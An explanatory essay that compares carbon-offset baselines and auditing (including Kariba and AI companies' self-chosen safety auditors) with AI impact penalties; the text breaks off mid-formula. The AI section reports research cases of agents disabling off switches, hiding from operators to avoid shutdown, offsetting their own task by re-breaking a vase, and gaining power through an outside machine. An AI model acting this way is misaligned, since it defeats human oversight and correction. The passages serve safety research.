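In *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025), Giles and Coglianese conclude that auditors selected and paid by developers can't guarantee that credits are worth what sellers claim. Giles told Drilled that 20 years of experience did not support such a guarantee.

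The Gujarat results support their diagnosis of the incentives and suggest that assigning verifiers at random could solve part of the problem. A randomly assigned verifier would have less reason to overlook unused stoves or a project that began years before it applied for credits. But nobody can check a forest baseline the way engineers in Gujarat could check a pollution reading, by returning to the same chimney and measuring again. As long as the methodology permits an inflated forecast, even an honest verifier has to approve it.

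A programme could instead ask independent auditors to choose the most likely baseline. That would remove the developer's discretion, but the auditor's choice would still be an estimate, and a repeat check could only compare it with another estimate.

### The auditors that AI companies have agreed to hire

Six AI companies also plan to rely on outside auditors. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. The accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI, agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's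 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

Each company hires its own auditor and presumably pays it, though the published commitments don't specify who pays or provide for random assignment or a common pool. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells AI audits and could gain from stricter requirements, but she describes the gap that mattered in Gujarat.

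Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives more detail about the company's own arrangements, naming METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, along with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. METR has begun to receive access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. Publication makes it harder for a company to hide a bad result, but Anthropic still chose the evaluators.

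The auditors mainly assess whether the companies' internal controls work. These controls should monitor what models can do, including risks from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, check whether models behave as intended, and stop them from entering computer systems in unintended ways. Some of this is more like measuring emissions from a chimney than estimating a baseline. An auditor can stage a forbidden action in a test environment and see whether the monitoring detects it, and a second team can repeat the test.

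The choice of standard is a bigger weakness. The companies have until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, to adopt minimum internal standards for the controls. A carbon verifier at least applies a rulebook that the programme has approved. If an AI company writes its own standard and the auditor checks only whether the company meets it, weak controls could pass just as inflated forest baselines did.

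## What independent data, later measurement and random assignment repair

Even an honest auditor has to approve an inflated baseline if the rules allow it, so reformers have tried to change how programmes set baselines. Each reform addresses only some of the three biases (selection, discretion and influence).

### Baselines for a whole country or province

Verra is replacing its older forest rulebooks with VM0048. A separate programme, Architecture for REDD+ Transactions (ART), credits governments under its TREES standard. Both rulebooks base their deforestation forecasts on the average yearly forest loss across a whole jurisdiction, such as a country or province, over the previous five or six years. Swinfield and colleagues explain that the analysis is done by independent data providers with no direct stake in the number of credits. The developer no longer picks the reference area or the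 forecasting method, which removes most of the discretion that inflated the first generation of forest credits.

Some of the problem survives in VM0048, which lets single projects claim a share of the jurisdiction's baseline, determined by a risk map. Such maps were unreliable under the old rulebooks. Even if an independent provider draws the map, developers who can see it can still choose project sites where it predicts too much clearing.

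Governments can also choose when to join. Suppose ten provinces each lost 100,000 hectares of forest a year in the reference period. Whatever the programme does, five will lose 60,000 hectares a year and the other five 140,000, perhaps because crop prices have shifted. A baseline of 100,000 is right on average. But if governments can see the change coming, only the five with falling losses will join, and each will earn credits for 40,000 hectares a year without doing anything. Errors of this size are realistic, since Swinfield and colleagues cite evidence that deforestation in jurisdictions without a programme has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%.

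They note that the errors would not be biased in one direction if jurisdictions enrolled at random, but this holds only if provinces that exceed their baseline owe credits. If those provinces just receive none, a random draw of two provinces of each kind would still produce credits for 80,000 hectares a year.

A jurisdiction's government has more influence over its baseline than a single landowner does, because it decides where roads go and how strictly to enforce the law. If it lets people clear an extra 1,000 hectares in one year of a five-year reference period, the baseline average rises by 200 hectares a year. Over five years of crediting, it would earn credits for saving 1,000 hectares, the same as the extra area it let people clear.

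These rules have little track record. Verra approved its first government-led programme only in June 2026, according to Carbon Pulse's *Verra approves first jurisdictional and nested REDD+ carbon programme* (2026).

### Correcting a forecast later: the Kariba project

A programme can also keep the forecast and correct it once the real figures are in. Under Verra's old VM0009 rulebook, the developer forecast forest clearing in a reference area and later had to compare the forecast with what had happened there. If the project had received too many credits, Verra would deduct the excess from future ones. The Kariba project in northern Zimbabwe became the main test of this approach. Its owner, Carbon Green Investments (CGI), started the project in 2011 and hired the Swiss firm South Pole to calculate and sell the credits.

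Verra suspended Kariba in October 2023, after a New Yorker article made serious allegations about it, and CGI withdrew the project from the registry in 2024. In September 2025, Verra announced that clearing in the reference area was significantly lower than forecast. Auditors had verified reductions of 42.0 million tons, which Verra accounted for as follows.

| What happened to the verified reductions | Million tons |
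|---|---|
| Issued as credits and justified by the corrected baseline | 11.6 |
| Issued in excess, already used by buyers | 10.3 |
| Issued in excess, not yet used | 4.9 |
| Verified but never issued | 10.1 |
| Paid into Verra's reserve against fires and other losses | 5.0 |

Of the 26.8 million credits issued, 15.2 million were excess, an over-crediting ratio of 2.3. The true excess may be larger, because the correction replaced the forecast but kept the developer's reference area. If people were more likely to clear the reference area than the project area, the corrected baseline is still too high. Several credit rating agencies have suggested a larger excess, according to *Verra doesn't have a good solution for excess crediting*, a commentary by Badgley, Allen and Chay (2025) for the research non-profit CarbonPlan.

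Kariba had left the registry, so Verra could not deduct the excess from future credits. Instead, it asked CGI to buy 15.2 million credits from other projects and cancel them, and invited the holders of the 4.9 million unused credits to cancel theirs. The 10.3 million used credits remain valid in the registry. Verra also deleted the reductions for which it had never issued credits, and cancelled Kariba's contribution to the reserve, in case people later clear the forest. That contribution can't make up for the excess, partly because the same forecast had inflated it. *Kariba, a deliberately manufactured 'scandal'*, an illuminem opinion piece defending the project, puts the corrected contribution at about 2.0 million.

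CGI rejected the demand. In a letter quoted in *Kariba carbon credits dispute escalates*, an article in the Zimbabwean paper NewsDay, the company replied that Verra itself had issued the credits after five audits, and asked for the supporting documents within seven days. *Carbon Cover Up*, in the same paper, criticized Verra for publishing neither its full report nor its calculations. South Pole maintains that it applied the rulebook correctly. In its *Response to Verra's final update on its Section 6 review into Kariba* (2026), it argues that the withdrawal "negated" a mechanism that would have corrected the excess. It had asked Verra to cancel the 2.5 million Kariba credits that South Pole still held.

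CGI's complaint about the missing calculations is fair. But the two companies' main defence, that they followed the rules, does not contradict Verra's finding, because the rules allowed the excess.

CarbonPlan's researchers attribute the withdrawal to a structural flaw. They argue that a developer who learns of a large excess has a reason to leave, since staying means paying for staff and audits without earning new credits. Kariba prevented an estimated 5.8 million more tons of emissions in the four years or so after its last audited period, according to the illuminem article. At that pace, CGI would have had to run the project for more than ten years to make up for the excess. Replacing the 10.3 million used credits at $3.60 each, the price of the lowest-rated forest credits, would cost about $37 million, while Verra had less than $24 million in net assets.

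The correction therefore applies only to projects that stay in the programme, and those with the largest debts have the most reason to leave. Selection happens when projects leave rather than when they join. A programme could prevent this by taking a deposit from developers or by withholding credits until it has checked the forecast.

### Measuring the baseline on matched land

Swinfield and colleagues want programmes to issue a project's credits only after researchers have measured clearing on matched control land over the same period. Developers would not wait longer, because programmes already measure clearing inside the project before issuing credits. Some rulebooks for tree planting and improved forest management are adopting this approach, but those for avoided deforestation have not. Swinfield and colleagues suggest that this is because developers could not predict how many credits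 they would earn, and because the results would cast doubt on existing projects.

An ex post baseline needs no forecast, so it has no forecasting error. It also removes the developer's discretion if an independent team chooses the control land by a method fixed in advance. If developers could try several matching methods and submit the best result, they would again be reporting the highest of several estimates. Developers also have little influence over distant control land, although loggers displaced by the project may clear some of it. Excluding land near the project helps only if those loggers stay nearby.

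Selection is the hardest bias for matching to remove, because owners' plans don't appear in the data. Matching methods performed reliably in tests on simulated landscapes where the true rate of deforestation is known. Those tests show that the statistics work, but they don't rule out hidden plans among real owners.

Estimates for single projects would also remain noisy, and a programme that never issues negative credits would issue too many overall. Suppose ten projects achieve nothing, and the errors in their estimates are spread evenly from −5,000 to +5,000 tons. If the programme credits the positive results and ignores the negative ones, it will issue about 12,500 credits for no reduction. It could avoid this by carrying negative balances forward, though developers can easily escape a debt, as Kariba shows. Swinfield and colleagues suggest that buyers spread their purchases over many projects,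 or that programmes issue fewer credits than the estimates support.

Accurate credits would cost more. If protecting the forest in the earlier example cost $200,000, its owner would break even at $4 a credit by selling 50,000 credits, but would need $20 a credit if the programme issued only the 10,000 the forest had earned.

### Discounts for uncertainty

Many rulebooks already deduct some credits to allow for uncertainty. Cabiyo and Field (2025) write in *Embracing imperfection* that the deduction is often 10% or less, and that developers don't get the credits back if their estimate proves right.

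A deduction of that size barely affects a large bias. It would cut the invented forest's 50,000 credits to 45,000, and the over-crediting ratio from 5 to 4.5. Only an 80% deduction would bring the credits down to the real reduction, and it would leave an accurately measured project with a fifth of the credits it had earned. Owners of good projects would then be the first to leave. Developers could also still choose among forecasts, and one could recover a 10% deduction by raising the forecast from 100,000 tons to about 105,600.

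Cabiyo and Field, one of whom works for a company in the carbon market, propose a reserve that would replace over-issued credits. Verra's existing reserve covers only physical losses, such as those from a forest fire. Under their plan, a project would first receive credits at the low end of its estimated range, and would get more if later evidence supported them. This would reward developers for reducing uncertainty, which a flat deduction does not do.

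A reserve can't make up for errors that mostly go in the same direction. Projects contribute 10% to 20% of their credits to Verra's reserve, but with an over-crediting ratio of 10.7, as in the first-generation forest projects, about 91% of credits would need replacing.

### The Paris Agreement's baseline rules and first credits

The Paris Agreement's crediting mechanism, known as Article 6.4, succeeds the CDM. Its baseline standard, UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, took effect in May 2025. Whoever writes a rulebook must start from the best available technology, a benchmark drawn from the best performers, or actual or past emissions. They must then adjust that figure downwards and separately estimate business-as-usual emissions using cautious assumptions. In each year of crediting, the lower of the two figures becomes the baseline. Baselines must also fall over time.

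Choosing the lower estimate reverses the bias that arises when developers choose the highest. If two estimates are each right on average and have independent errors of equal spread, the lower one is 0.56 standard deviations too low on average. With a correct baseline of 60,000 tons and a standard deviation of 20,000, the average result would be about 48,700 tons. But if both estimates use the same inflated input, their errors are not independent, and the lower one can still be far too high.

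A baseline's starting point affects how much a project can influence it. A plant that makes HFC-23 could raise a benchmark based on its own past emissions, but couldn't do much to raise one based on its best-run competitors. The standard also encourages fixed values in place of figures chosen for each project. That reduces discretion but can bring back selection, as California's regional averages did.

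The first Article 6.4 credits don't test this standard. They went to a project that distributes efficient cookstoves in Myanmar. The project had moved from the CDM and still used a CDM rulebook with some updated values. UNFCCC's *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement* (2026) reports that the updates cut the number of credits by about 40%. The chair of the mechanism's supervisory body said this ensured that every credited ton was real. South Korean companies can use some of the credits in their national emissions trading system.

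The campaign group Carbon Market Watch, formerly CDM Watch, disputes that claim. Its *Out of the frying pan, into the cookstove* (2026) estimates that the project will still receive about seven times too many credits. The group suggests that the original baseline may have been overestimated by as much as 1,100%, which would put it at 12 times the right level. If the credits were inflated to the same degree, a 40% cut would leave 7.2 times too many, which matches the group's estimate. *Carbon Credits Under Fire* (2026), by another campaign group, Global Forest Coalition, attributes to Carbon Market Watch the much harsher estimate that only one credit in 26 is likely to be real. The factor of seven is the safer figure because it comes from Carbon Market Watch's own publication.

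Verification was also weak. According to Global Forest Coalition's *Open Letter to the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body* (2026), the verifier worked remotely because of the conflict in Myanmar and relied on 22 online interviews, although the project had distributed nearly a million stoves. Even if these had been a random sample of households and 60% of them used the stove, the true share could have been about 20 percentage points higher or lower. The letter asks the supervisory body to suspend the credits and investigate. More than 165 other projects are moving over from the CDM, so the mechanism's early record will depend heavily on how well it corrects the old rules.

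### A lottery among applicants

Random assignment deals with hidden plans, which matching can't. A programme would accept applications from more landowners than it intended to pay, choose the winners by lottery, and monitor everyone's land by satellite. Winners and losers all wanted to join, so on average they differ only in whether they won. The credits for the whole group would be

credits = number of winners × (losers' average emissions − winners' average emissions)

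Suppose 200 owners apply and 100 win places by lottery. Three quarters of the applicants would keep their forest anyway, and the rest would clear it and release 400 tons each. The losers therefore release 100 tons on average. If all the winners keep their forests, the programme issues 10,000 credits, which matches the tons of emissions it prevented. A regulator who assumed that every applicant would clear the land would issue 40,000.

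Selection still affects who applies, but it no longer inflates the credits, because it affects winners and losers equally. Nobody gets to choose the comparison, and winners can't raise the baseline by changing how they treat their own land.

The lottery doesn't show which winners prevented emissions. Dividing the credits equally gives each winner 100, although 75 of them prevented nothing and 25 prevented 400 tons each. The total is right, so the equal split doesn't matter for the climate, but the 25 may find that 100 credits don't cover the income they give up. If they stop applying, the programme will pay only people who change nothing, and the lottery will correctly show that the programme has no effect.

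Small lotteries also give imprecise estimates. The estimate of 100 tons per site would have a standard error of 17 tons with 100 losers and 55 tons with 10. Losers may change their behaviour, for example by keeping their trees to apply again, and loggers displaced by the winners may move onto the losers' land. Owners who won't accept the risk of losing will stay out, so the result applies only to those willing to enter.

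### Paying for honest forecasts

A programme still needs a forecast to set a baseline for one forest. It could pay independent experts for accurate forecasts, but once it funds the project, it can't check their forecast of how much forest would have been cleared without the project.

Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in decision markets, where experts earn money for improving forecasts that someone then uses to choose between options. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers. Current forecasts give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance, but an expert believes A's chance is 70%. If she reports this, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because she hasn't improved the forecast for B and nobody can check the one for A. If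 she also pretends that B's chance is 65%, the manager hires A and the expert is paid for improving A's forecast.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm had already proved that no payment rule can make honesty the best policy in such a market if the manager always picks the option with the best forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues extended the result by showing that rewards can make honesty strictly the best choice if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the experts report. The manager must sometimes choose at random, and must divide the expert's reward by the probability that the chosen option had of being selected.

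To see why this works, suppose the manager has a 90% chance of hiring the favourite and a 10% chance of hiring the other developer. The expert earns $1,000 times the reduction in squared error compared with the previous forecast. If the manager hires A, her honest improvement for A earns her $10 on average, since 1,000 × (0.7 − 0.6)² = 10. If the manager hires B, her false report about B costs her $22.50 on average, since 1,000 × (0.8 − 0.65)² = 22.50.

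| Expert's report | Average reward if the manager always hires the favourite | Average reward with random choice and reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: A 70%, B 80% | $0 | 0.1 × ($10 ÷ 0.1) + 0.9 × ($0 ÷ 0.9) = $10 |
| False: A 70%, B 65% | $10 | 0.9 × ($10 ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (−$22.50 ÷ 0.1) = −$12.50 |

The probabilities cancel, so the expert's average reward is the same as if the manager could check both forecasts. The expert can no longer gain by steering the decision. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that forecasters don't need to know the exact probabilities, as long as they trust that every option has a chance of being chosen.

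To keep the forecasts honest, the manager must hire the less promising developer 10% of the time. Lowering that probability makes the rare payments larger. At 1%, the $10 reward becomes $1,000 when A is hired, and the manager's possible loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The theorem also assumes that experts care only about their rewards and treat each forecast separately. A consultant whose client wants the project approved would not meet the first assumption.

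A crediting programme could use the same method by randomly leaving one in ten approved forests unfunded and paying forecasters according to how accurately they predicted clearing there. Forecasters wouldn't know in advance which forests would go unfunded, so they would have a reason to forecast honestly for all of them instead of inflating their predictions. Each forecast would still be uncertain.

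*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) offers a way to avoid the random choices. Experts forecast a related outcome that people can observe whichever option is chosen. For a forest project, that could be clearing on matched land elsewhere. These forecasts are easy to check, but their usefulness depends on how closely the two pieces of land match.

### Whether to repair offsets or phase them out

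Swinfield and colleagues would repair forest crediting with independent data and ex post controls. Romm and colleagues would phase out most offsets and have buyers fund such projects as a contribution instead. Both groups accept that most existing credits are unsound, but they disagree about whether the remaining errors can be made small enough and what would happen to the forests if companies could no longer buy offsets.

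The climate responds to total emissions, so large errors in crediting individual projects are tolerable if they cancel out across a programme. Choosing participants by lottery makes these errors cancel out on average, and using matched controls comes close if participants' undisclosed plans have little effect on emissions. Neither method helps much where there is nothing comparable to measure, as with a policy that covers a whole country.

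The record of reforms favours phasing offsets out. Accurate accounting would have cut the credits from first-generation forest projects by about 90%, so developers and registries have had little reason to adopt it. Verra's correction rule failed at Kariba when it was needed, and the updated calculation in Myanmar may have left most of the excess in place.

The main argument on the other side is that forests need the money. Swinfield and colleagues put the shortfall in forest conservation funding at $216 billion a year, and most of the projects they assessed did reduce deforestation. They accept that accurate credits would have to cost more. At an over-crediting ratio of 10.7, a buyer of $3.60 credits was unknowingly paying about $39 for each ton of real reductions. It is uncertain whether companies would pay that price openly, and just as uncertain whether they would keep paying for contributions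 that don't count against their own emissions.

The researchers who want repair don't all defend offsetting. Swinfield's co-authors disagree about how essential carbon markets are, but they argue that if people trade forest credits, each credit should represent the carbon benefit claimed for it. The better measurements they propose would also help anyone funding a forest as a contribution rather than an offset, who still needs to know which projects work. Until programmes know whether the repairs work, selling the results as contributions is safer.

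## Baselines in penalties for an AI's side effects

Carbon programmes pay for the difference between a baseline and what happened. Some AI researchers have proposed penalizing an AI system for a similar difference, so that it completes its task and leaves everything else roughly as it would have been. They call this an impact penalty. Like a carbon credit, it depends on an estimate of something nobody observes, in this case the state of the world if the system had not acted.

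The proposal comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A designer can easily reward a robot for carrying a box across a room. But if a vase stands in the shortest path, a robot with only that reward will knock it over, and no designer can list every object a robot should leave alone. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that people have already arranged most surroundings to suit themselves, so a penalty for large changes can be a rough substitute for that list.

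### The form of the penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

task reward − β × *d*(current state, baseline state)

The deviation measure *d* gives the distance between the world and the baseline state, and β sets how much that distance counts. Suppose the penalty is 5 points for breaking a vase and 5 points for breaking some eggs. If the robot loses only 1 point for the time it takes to walk round the vase, it does so. If it earns 50 points for making an omelette, it still breaks the eggs. The designer has to choose a baseline state and a way to measure the distance from it, but doesn't have to label either effect as good or bad.

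### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the penalty rises even if the agent does nothing. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt, which the researchers call interference.

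An inaction baseline removes that incentive. It is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start, and the customer eats the sushi there too. But it creates a different problem when the agent's task is to prevent something. Suppose a vase on the belt will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, an intact vase counts as a departure from it. If the penalty is 1 point per step, an agent that leaves the vase safe for 15 more steps ends with 35 points, while one that collects the reward, puts the vase back and lets it break after 3 steps ends with 47. Researchers call this behavior offsetting, a term unrelated to carbon offsets.

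In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed a stepwise inaction baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of it when they revised their paper. With this baseline, the penalty compares the current state with the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase, when it earns the reward, and is not penalized for leaving the vase where it is. Putting the vase back would be a new change and would incur its own penalty.

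The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts an intact vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, so the immediate penalty is small. When the vase later breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so the baseline also contains a broken vase. Inaction rollouts fix this by simulating the future from both the current state and the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing in either case. The vase breaks only in the simulation from the current state, and the penalty includes that difference. These rollouts require a model that predicts how the world will develop.

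### Measuring the distance from the baseline

A designer could measure deviation by how hard it would be for the agent to return the world to the baseline state. This gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more at no extra cost. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead:

*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0)

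The sum runs over all *N* possible states *s*, and *R*(*x*, *s*) is a score from 0 to 1 that rises with how quickly the agent can get from *x* to *s*. Breaking a second vase puts more states out of reach, so the penalty rises again.

Turner and colleagues generalised this from reaching states to achieving goals. Their attainable utility penalty gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and charges it for changing how well it could pursue them:

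*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| ÷ Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

*R*(*s*, *a*) is the task reward for action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* and then pursued only that goal. The division puts the penalty on a common scale, and λ is the penalty's weight.

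Suppose that after doing nothing the agent could earn 10, 8 and 6 points on three auxiliary goals, and that after breaking the vase it could earn 10, 2 and 6. The change is 6 points out of a total of 24, or 0.25. With the weight of 0.67 that Turner and colleagues used by default, breaking the vase lowers the agent's score by about 0.17 points. Under their default settings, a two-step detour on the way to a reward of 1 lowers it by less than 0.01, so the agent takes the detour. Random goals can work because breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase. In one of their tests, five random goals were enough.

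The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If it counted only losses, an agent about to be shut down could hide from its operators without penalty, since a running agent can achieve more than one that is switched off.

A penalty based on comparing single steps can still be too small for such an action. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives the agent 1 point for every step it stays on, future points lose 0.4% of their value per step, and the agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points on that goal. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next. The penalty before scaling is therefore 1, although the real choice is between running indefinitely and shutting down. The version of Turner's agent that learned without simulating the future failed the off-switch test for this reason.

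### What the agents did in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, small simulated rooms made of squares. The table shows what agents learned to do with one version of relative reachability. In the box test, a box blocks the way, and an agent taking the shortest route pushes it into a corner where nobody can retrieve it.

| Baseline | Sushi test | Vase test | Box test |
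|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | took the sushi off the belt | kept the vase safe | took the longer, safe route |
| Inaction | left the sushi alone | put the vase back to break | took the longer, safe route |
| Stepwise inaction | left the sushi alone | kept the vase safe | took the longer, safe route |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test. In those two tests, a penalty with a badly chosen baseline was therefore worse than no penalty, because the penalty created the bad behaviour. The penalty did help in the box test, where the agent without one took the shortest route.

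The results also depended on the deviation measure. With the inaction baseline, agents did not put the vase back under some penalties that ignored travel time and counted only losses. Lifting the vase is reversible, so those penalties did not penalise it and the agent had nothing to undo. But in an off-switch test with the same baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone.

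The problem was easier in these tests than it would be elsewhere, for two reasons. The researchers had a perfect simulator, so they could compute what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. They also chose β separately for each test, using a measure of true performance that the agent could not see. A designer who had such a measure in the real world could use it as the agent's reward.

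*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later used large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. With only one random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects.

### Whether an agent should undo its own effects

The stepwise baseline removes every incentive to undo an effect. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that this goes too far. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

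With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. From then on, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to spend time closing the door. In an inaction baseline that runs from the start, the agent never opens the door and the vase survives, so the real agent can avoid the penalty by closing the door behind it.

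The 2020 paper therefore recommends the inaction baseline and relies on the task reward to stop the agent from undoing its own work. The agent would have no reason to put the rescued vase back if it earned points for every step the vase stayed intact, instead of once for lifting it.

The team tested a related method that rewards an agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks. Without a baseline, the agent took the sushi every time, because some future task might involve sushi. With an inaction baseline, it never took the sushi. A neural-network approximation of the method interfered in 64% of episodes without the baseline and 5% with it. The researchers needed the approximation for a larger puzzle, where it still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the reward.

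Lindner and colleagues agree that some undoing is desirable but object to this solution for three reasons. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing the finished task may also be large enough to make it ignore the harm the task causes. Many tasks have no clear end. An agent that keeps earning points after it finishes also has a reason to resist being switched off. Lindner and colleagues instead suggest using a causal map of the task, so that the agent may undo the steps it took towards the goal but not the consequences of reaching it. This would distinguish the door from the vase on the belt, but only for tasks with a clear goal.

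### When doing nothing is unsafe

Doing nothing is harmless for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that it would probably cause a crash if the agent were driving a car on a highway. The inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

A disastrous baseline distorts the penalty. If the penalty counts any change, the agent is penalized for driving safely, because keeping the car on the road is a large departure from the crash. If it counts only losses, almost nothing is penalized, because almost every outcome is better than the crash. Krakovna and colleagues had noted in the earlier paper that an agent driving on a winding road would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. An inflated forecast of deforestation has a similar effect, since a forest that loses many trees still looks like a success.

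The 2020 paper defends the baseline as a description of what happens by default, not what is safe. If a bad outcome would have happened anyway, the agent didn't cause it. That reasoning works for a bystander in a restaurant, but an agent in charge of a car is responsible for preventing the crash. It needs a baseline such as "keep following the road". Designers would have to write one for each task, which brings back some of the work the penalty was supposed to save.

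Lindner and colleagues raise further problems that would remain even with a safe baseline:

- In a chaotic world, almost any action eventually changes the weather. An agent that could predict this would find every action costly, so a better model of the world could push it towards doing nothing.
- A penalty on the amount of waste from a chemical plant would favour a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. It would also discourage the plant from capturing carbon dioxide at no cost.
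- The range of useful weights may be narrow. If an agent does nothing at a weight of 1.0 and causes damage below 0.95, a designer who lowers the weight in steps of 0.1 will jump from useless to harmful.

One proposal for dealing with chaos is to compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, instead of two specific futures. But Krakovna and colleagues give an example in which probabilities are not enough. A visitor enters a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not stop the visitor from knocking it over, and should not break the vase itself when the visitor would have left it intact. The penalty therefore has to depend on what the visitor would have done on this occasion. A simulator can replay the scene with the same random numbers, but the researchers don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

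Attainable utility also measures only what the agent itself can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that an action can hurt someone without reducing what the agent can do. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe another loophole. An agent that must not become more powerful could build a second machine outside its control and let that machine become powerful, which resembles leakage from a forest project.

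### Harm to a particular person

Impact penalties compare states of the world. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare outcomes for a person. They define the harm of an action as the amount by which the person would have been better off, on average, had the agent taken a default action instead:

harm = Σ *P*(*y*\* | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max(0, *U*(*y*\*) − *U*(*y*))

*U* measures how well off the person is. The agent took action *a* in circumstances *x*, and outcome *y* followed. The sum covers every outcome *y*\* that the default action might have produced, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The maximum means that only outcomes in which the person would have been better off count.

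Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The table shows outcomes for 100 patients, assuming that treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have survived untreated and patients who would have died.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
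| Survive, and would have survived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |

Both treatments save 80 patients, so an agent that looks only at recovery rates is indifferent between them. With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1. Richens and colleagues subtract the harm, multiplied by a weight, from the agent's objective. Any positive weight makes treatment 1 the better choice, and doctors prefer it too.

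Another of their examples shows how avoiding risk differs from avoiding harm. An AI assistant manages an $80 investment with an expected return of $100, and could add a guaranteed $10 to the return. An assistant that penalises variation never adds the $10. It rescales the investment or cancels it, depending on how strongly it dislikes variation, because it treats market swings as its own doing. An assistant that penalises harm never reduces the expected return.

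Richens and colleagues also prove that no objective based only on circumstances, actions and outcomes can reliably avoid harm. Under mild conditions, some change in the environment will always lead an agent with such an objective to choose a needlessly harmful action, even if it retrains. With the two treatments, for example, a designer could subtract points for deaths after treatment 2, and the agent would choose treatment 1. If the treatments then swapped mechanisms, both would still save 80% of patients. The agent would retrain on the same recovery rates and keep choosing treatment 1, but out of every 100 patients, that treatment would now kill 10 who would otherwise have lived.

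The theorem shows that avoiding harm requires counterfactual knowledge, but it doesn't show that anyone can obtain that knowledge. Suppose a large randomised trial finds that 50% of untreated patients survive and 80% of treated ones do. The 20 deaths per 100 treated patients could all be people who would also have died without treatment, or all people who would have lived without it, so the harm could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. A lottery among landowners likewise gives only a total. A total is enough for carbon accounting, but not for measuring harm under this definition, which depends on what would have happened to each person.

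Expected harm also depends on the choice of default. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo or standard clinical practice. If treatment 2 were standard practice and the two treatments' effects were independent, about 16 patients in 100 would die under treatment 1 who would have lived under treatment 2. Treatment 1's expected harm would rise from 0 to 0.16, even though the treatment itself hadn't changed.

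Even so, a penalty for harm might reduce benefits only slightly in practice. The researchers modelled doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using data from randomised trials. A dose low enough to cut expected harm by 90% reduced the average benefit by only 2%. Those figures depend on the model's assumptions about how each patient would have fared without the drug.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to sequences of decisions and make the missing information explicit. They penalise an action *a* by its harm rate, the share of people who would do worse with it than with a reference action *a*′. If outcomes follow bell curves linked in a standard way, the rate is

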